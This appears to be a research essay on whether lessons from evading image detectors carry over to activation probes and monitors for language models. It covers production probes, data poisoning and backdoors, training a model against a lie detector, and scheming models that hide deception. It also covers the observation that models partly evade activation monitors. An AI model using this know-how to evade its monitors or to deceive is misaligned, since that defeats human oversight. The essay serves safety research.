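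Part of the gain was also an artefact of counting refusals by searching replies for stock phrases. When the researchers checked 135 replies to harmful requests that the search had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial, sanitised or refusals that the search had missed. A monitor that tracks the model's decision to refuse may therefore seem to be an independent check on the model's behaviour while mostly duplicating that decision. It would be least useful on a request that the model shows no tendency to refuse.

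### Probes in production

AI companies already run activation probes, mainly as a first filter that uses little compute. Kramár and colleagues developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google runs in Gemini. Of the changes from the training data, longer prompts were the hardest for the probes to handle. The team trained them on short prompts, but users can submit a prompt of a million tokens, most of it harmless code.

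Averaging the token scores fails when a short harmful request appears in a long prompt. Suppose the ten tokens of a harmful request each score 5 and all other tokens score −1. The average is 2 in a prompt of 20 tokens, but −0.94 in one of 1,000. Taking the highest single score gives 5 in both cases, but then one high-scoring token in a long harmless prompt can cause a false alarm. A compromise is to average over every window of ten neighbouring tokens and take the highest average. The harmful request still scores 5, while a single token scoring 5 among harmless neighbours gives a window average of −0.4.

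The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected works this way, with learned weights for the tokens in each window. An attention probe also learns token weights, but over the whole prompt at once. The table compares the selected probe with other detectors.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
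| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Probe using the highest single scores | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Selected probe, highest window average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The linear probe detected short attacks reasonably well but missed nearly all long ones. Training on long prompts was one way to fix this, but it made training 22 times as expensive. The selected probe's overall error was close to that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The probe did worse than Flash on attacks spread over several turns of conversation, missing 26% of them compared with Flash's 14%.

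The probe also flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, there would be about 70 false alarms for each attack. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a language model. Passing on 8% of requests gave a lower measured error than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide.

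Anthropic also had reason to look for a cheaper method, because its earlier safety classifiers added 23% to computing costs, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes their replacement. Like Google's probes, these systems look for misuse by people, not deception by the model. OpenAI also uses activation probes on its own agents. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes them as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, below a language model that reviews the agent's work, two further levels of automated investigation, and human responders.

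Anthropic is also trying to read activations without deciding in advance what to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee that every statement in a description is true.

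Interest in such tools has grown because models' written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations.

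## What does the image record predict for monitors of language models?

The record of image detectors predicts that monitors of language models will do worst against people who can run attacks on the model's weights, and against training that rewards the model for passing the monitor. It also predicts that attackers who poison training data carefully can hide backdoors from many detectors. It is a much poorer guide to a model that hides its intentions for its own reasons, because no image classifier has had a reason to evade its detector.

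The table compares these four sources of pressure with the closest experiments on images.

| Source of pressure | What it changes | Closest image experiment | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user | The prompt | Anomalies altered to pass an OOD detector | Close if the user has the weights, loose otherwise |
| A poisoner | Part of the training data | Backdoors designed to blend in with clean images | Close |
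| Training that rewards passing the monitor | The model's weights | Attacks that add the detector's score to the loss | Partial |
| A model with a reason to hide | Its own behaviour, and perhaps its activations | Near-OOD images that nobody altered | Loose |

### A user who chooses the input

A user who words a harmful request to get it past a monitor is doing much the same thing as the attackers who disguised anomalies as normal images. Those attackers defeated detectors that had been nearly perfect on unaltered images. The image record therefore predicts that a monitor's catch rate will fall steeply from its level on ordinary harmful requests once users who have the weights start designing requests to evade it.

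Some methods look for directions in a language model's activations that signal harmful behaviour. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) points out that similar methods once detected adversarial images, until newer attacks defeated them. Carlini and Tramèr, who broke many of the image detectors, are among the co-authors, so the warning is informed but not independent.

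Users can also change their input more freely than image attackers could. Image researchers set a perturbation budget because an attacker could otherwise change the label trivially, by replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. A harmful answer is harmful whatever the prompt, so Rando and colleagues see no natural limit on how far a prompt may differ from an ordinary one. The user can invent a persona, spread the request over several turns, or split it into questions that look harmless separately.

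The image record most closely matches the case of language models whose weights anyone can download. A company that hosts its own model hides the weights and the monitor's score, so a user may learn only whether a request went through. The closest image experiments to that case are those in which attackers prepared images on one network and tried them on another, with mixed success.

This prediction would be wrong if skilled attackers with the model's weights, the monitor and plenty of time could get only a few percent of harmful requests past the monitor at a 1% false-alarm rate. A request would count as getting past only if it also drew a useful harmful answer from the model, since a garbled prompt that evades the monitor is no threat if the model can't interpret it either.

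### A poisoner who shapes the training data

Poisoning a language model works much like poisoning an image classifier. When Qi and colleagues designed poisoned images to blend in with clean ones, four detectors removed at most 13% of the poisoned images. We should therefore expect monitors that flag unusual activations to catch backdoors made by standard methods but miss many designed to blend in. These stealthier backdoors will probably also be somewhat less reliable, as they were in images.

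Some differences favour the defender. Language models go through several stages of training, and Rando and colleagues note that a later stage can overwrite poison from an earlier one. The planted behaviour, such as giving harmful answers, is also often one that developers train against anyway. The image detectors searched the training data for poison, whereas a monitor can examine inputs that contain the trigger as the model receives them. ARC expects that recognising a trigger when it arrives will be "radically easier" than finding a backdoor by inspecting the model.

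Other differences favour the poisoner. An image backdoor changes a label, but a language model's backdoor could do something as vague as spreading misinformation, so the defender may not know what to look for in the output. Defences are also hard to test properly, because a clean comparison requires training the model with and without the poison. One training run of a leading model can cost millions of dollars, so most of the evidence will come from small models.

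ARC proposes a contest that could settle whether this prediction is right, in which the defender must commit to a detection method before the attacker decides how to insert the backdoor. The prediction would be wrong if attackers studied the method and it still reliably caught the triggers of their working backdoors.

### Training that rewards passing the monitor

A developer might use a monitor during training to discourage deception, for example by rewarding the model for

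task reward − λ · monitor score

Apart from the reversed signs, this training objective has almost the same form as the one that got every distorted image past the Mahalanobis detector in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*. The image record predicts that such training will reduce the monitor's alarms more than it reduces deception.

Training a model against a monitor only partly resembles an image attack, because training changes the weights, while an image attack changes the pixels and leaves the network unchanged. Changing the weights gives the optimiser more freedom, since it can alter the features that the monitor reads. But training can also lower the monitor's score by making the model stop deceiving anyone, whereas an image attack has to lower the score without changing what the image shows.

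Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, examined when training leads to the honest solution. In their setup, a truthful answer was worth 1, a lie that the detector missed was worth 2, and a lie that it caught was worth −1. If the detector catches a share p of lies, the average lie is worth

2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p

so telling the truth pays better once the detector catches more than a third of lies. However, this average treats all lies as equally easy to catch. A lie of a kind that the detector never catches is still worth 2, so the highest-paid policy is to tell only such lies, as Cundy and Gleave acknowledge.

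Training nevertheless produced honest models when the detector caught enough lies, or when a strong penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour. Learning from fixed pairs of answers, which gives the model little chance to explore, also kept deception below 25% at realistic catch rates. However, raising the catch rate from 35% to 99.8% required accepting a rise in the false-alarm rate from zero to 25%.

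Their detector read the activations of the original model, not the model being trained, so the trained model could change its answers but not how the detector computed features from them. In this respect, the experiment was closer to an image attack than training directly on the model's own activations would be, and we can't assume the honest results would carry over to such training.

To refute the prediction, researchers would need a test of honesty that was not used in training. If that test showed that lies fell as much as the monitor's alarms did, even after long training in which the model explored freely, the analogy with image attacks would not hold.

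### A model with its own reason to hide

ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* treats ordinary training as an attacker that plants a backdoor in a scheming model, which behaves well only during training. It is hard to decide how powerful this imaginary attacker should be, because an attacker without constraints always wins and any particular constraint may be unrealistic.

The analogy offers some reassurance, because training would remove bad behaviour that appeared often. Any that remains must therefore be rare, which favours the defender in the backdoor game that Christiano and colleagues studied. But that game assumes a random trigger, whereas a scheming model would choose when to misbehave.

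Erik Jenner and colleagues, in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, raise a different objection to the analogy. A backdoored model has practised its bad behaviour in training, while a scheming model would do it "zero-shot", without having done it before. Some defences against backdoors therefore don't carry over to scheming. For example, fine-tuning on trusted data often weakens a backdoor, but a scheming model has already been trained on similar data and behaves well on it. Jenner and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples may be a better stand-in for scheming than backdoors are.

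Near-OOD images seem an even closer match to deception that a model arrives at by itself, at least when the model knows nothing about its monitor. Most planted backdoors are probably easier to detect than such images, for reasons given in an earlier section, so detectors fitted only to normal activations will probably do much worse on this kind of deception than on backdoors. Probes could do better if the lies they were trained on share features with the new deception.

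The near-total failures under attack are weaker evidence here, because an optimiser aimed at the detector caused them. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini told alignment researchers that attacking a system is a good way to estimate its worst case. If a determined attacker can't make the system fail, it won't fail by chance either. That seems right, but a successful attack shows only that a failure exists, and a model that isn't looking for it may never come across it. How much the attack results matter therefore depends on how well a model can search for ways past its monitor.

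A detector fitted without examples of deception would refute the prediction if it caught unplanted deception about as reliably as it caught planted backdoors. Nobody can run that test properly yet because researchers lack deceptive outputs with trustworthy labels.

### The case for transfer

The most general argument is that a monitor's score is a target for anything that can optimise against it. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* warns that exploitable systems will cause a wide variety of alignment proposals to fail. It adds that greater ability need not fix the problem, since superhuman game-playing systems like AlphaZero remain highly vulnerable to attack. The argument is strong for training and for users with the weights, because an optimiser can use the score in both cases, but weaker for a deployed model that never sees its monitor's score.

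Like image detectors, monitors also depend on known anomalies. Layer weights that Kamoi and Kobayashi fitted on house numbers did worse than guessing on photographs of scenes. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that deception researchers have a more basic problem, because they lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

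Their doubts concern what the existing examples show:

- **Reflexes.** An opossum that plays dead deceives by instinct, while a poker player bluffs because of what the other player will believe. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be more like the opossum.
- **Role-play.** One test of honesty casts the model as an agent guarding a secret facility, who has reason to lie to the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its posture and gaze, as if writing fiction. When asked who would write prompts like those in this test, it often guessed an AI researcher.
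- **Changed beliefs.** When told in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different model, Gemini was hard to talk out of it. It may have accepted the claim instead of lying about its identity.

The role-play objection also applies to the simulated insider trader, a scenario on which researchers have tested several probes. A model's written reasoning can settle some cases, but Smith and colleagues note that labels based on it count deception as honest whenever the model doesn't mention the deception in that reasoning. A detector tested on such labels might recognise only deception that the model has put into words.

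This is worse than the position of image researchers, who always knew which pictures showed house numbers. It shows how little we know, but it isn't evidence that probes fail. The probes that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained on many kinds of falsehood detected sabotage in settings they hadn't been trained on, which the tuned image detectors often failed to do. Smith and colleagues consider known falsehoods a promising target, although working out what a model believes raises many of the same problems.

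Good and bad behaviour may also share features. Filan, who raised the board-game objection, doubted that any notion of a mechanism could distinguish an AI that finds a new way to deflect a meteor from one that uses the meteor as a distraction while it takes over. The image record supports this worry, as the example of the fox and the cat showed.

Xu proposed a narrower monitor, which would let the AI protect the diamond in ARC's vault by any means, however novel, provided that the sensors report a diamond because one is there. Suppose a camera and a scale each report a diamond half the time, and always together, because a real diamond sets off both. If they were independent, both would report one only a quarter of the time. The detector should flag any case in which both report a diamond without this common cause. This approach would avoid many false alarms, but Xu conceded that the distinction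 might not make sense, and experiments so far have used much simpler detectors.

### The case against transfer

Text is discrete, which makes gradient attacks harder because an attacker can't change a word slightly, as they can the brightness of a pixel. When Adam Gleave asked at Carlini's talk whether this would make language models easier to defend, Carlini thought it might. An image classifier can have a million continuous inputs, while a prompt might have a thousand words, each from a vocabulary of about a hundred thousand tokens. But he worried that defences would be much harder to evaluate. He said he could judge a defence against adversarial images in two days, but doubted that anyone knew how to do this for a language model.

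Weak tests misled image researchers even when strong ones were available. Carlini showed this with a defence published at a leading security conference. The defence classified 92% of ordinary images correctly, but its accuracy rose to almost 100% under its designers' own attack, which should have been a warning that the attack was broken. Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%. Some recent work still doesn't test whether an attacker could evade the detector. EleutherAI, for example, found that off-the-shelf methods detected adversarial images fairly easily, but didn't run this harder test.

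According to Rando and colleagues, the strongest attacks on text models often come from people rather than gradient-based methods, so a failed automated attack is even weaker evidence of robustness for text than for images. The discreteness of text hinders gradient-based attacks, but it does not protect a model that also accepts images. It also does not protect a monitor that developers use in training, because training adjusts continuous weights.

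The defender can also keep the monitor private. Rando and colleagues accept that complex defences and secrecy have clearly helped protect users from harmful content, but warn that these measures also prevent outsiders from testing the system rigorously. The image record suggests that hiding only the monitor achieves little, because attackers defeated the kernel density and Mahalanobis detectors using copies they had fitted on separate data. Hiding the model's weights as well probably helps more, since many of the images in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* stopped working on a second network.

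A monitor is harder to keep secret from the model itself. Google and OpenAI have publicly described their activation probes, so a model could learn from its training data what kind of monitor it is likely to face. If a company also discards every version of a model that its monitor flags, it selects for versions that pass, even though the monitor's score never enters the reward.

A deployed model lacks the image attacker's main tool, gradient descent, which Carlini described as basically the only way to make adversarial images. A model answering a question receives neither a gradient nor a score from its monitor, and even the image searches that did without gradients used thousands of scores. This is a good reason, but not a decisive one, to expect less evasion from a model than from an attacker with the weights. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera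 and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models partly evaded activation monitors in simple experiments, although larger models were not consistently better at controlling their activations.

The most interesting argument against applying the image record to language models is that deception may require some computation that the model can't remove. ARC suggests that it may be "fundamentally impossible" for a robber to steal a diamond while it stays on camera for the normal reason, which is that the diamond is still there. Similarly, a model that plans to mislead someone has to represent the plan somehow, and an honest model doesn't. Image attackers faced no such constraint, because a mailbox's features don't have to differ from a stop sign's.

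But a computation can exist without affecting a particular score. For example, Christiano and colleagues' logical formula contains a backdoor, yet every gate receives only ordinary combinations of signals. The argument also applies mainly to strategic deception, since a reflex like the opossum's may not need a plan.

ARC sees a possible way around such hiding. In its cryptographic example, anyone with the attacker's secret key could easily tell the backdoored function from the honest one. Developers can observe all of training, which may give them something like that key. This argument supports looking for better monitors, but it gives little assurance about monitors that read one layer and compute a distance or a weighted sum.

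### A hundred deceptive outputs in a million

Even when nobody attacks a monitor, most of its alarms can be false if the outputs it is meant to catch are rare. Suppose a model produces a million outputs, of which 100 are deceptive, and the monitor flags 5% of the normal ones. It raises 49,995 false alarms, however many of the deceptive outputs it catches. The table gives results for three catch rates. The middle rate, 35.6%, is the share of anomalies that the detector of Rozumnyi and colleagues caught on Fi-ImageNet-1k at the same false-alarm rate, the best result there for an ImageNet classifier.

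| Catch rate | Deceptive outputs caught | Deceptive outputs missed | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95 | 5 | 1 in 527 |
| 35.6% | about 36 | about 64 | 1 in 1,400 |
| 5% (guessing) | 5 | 95 | 1 in 10,000 |

This figure shows what a monitor would achieve if deceptive outputs were as hard to distinguish from honest ones as the Fi-ImageNet-1k images are from normal ones. Those images are unusually hard to distinguish, so the figure does not predict how well a monitor would detect deception.

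False alarms are easier to fix than missed cases. Suppose a language model reviews every flagged output, dismisses 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real cases. With the 95% monitor, this leaves about 500 false alarms and 86 real cases, so roughly one in seven of the remaining flags is real. With the 35.6% monitor, it leaves about 32 real cases, or one in 17. The reviewer can't recover the 64 real cases that this monitor missed, because it only sees flagged outputs.

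The protection a given catch rate provides also depends on whether an attacker must evade the monitor once or every time. If attempts are independent, a user who can retry has better than even odds of getting past a 95% monitor within 14 attempts. But if a model must deceive ten times to do any damage, even the 35.6% monitor would catch it at least once with a probability of about 99%. In practice the attempts won't be independent. A monitor that misses one kind of lie will probably miss it again, which would make the chance of catching the model lower than 99%.

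On these assumptions, nearly all alarms from a monitor working alone will be false. This prediction would be wrong if deception were far more common than one output in 10,000, or if a monitor on live traffic caught 95% of deceptive outputs while flagging fewer than about one normal output in 10,500. At that rate, half of its alarms would be real.
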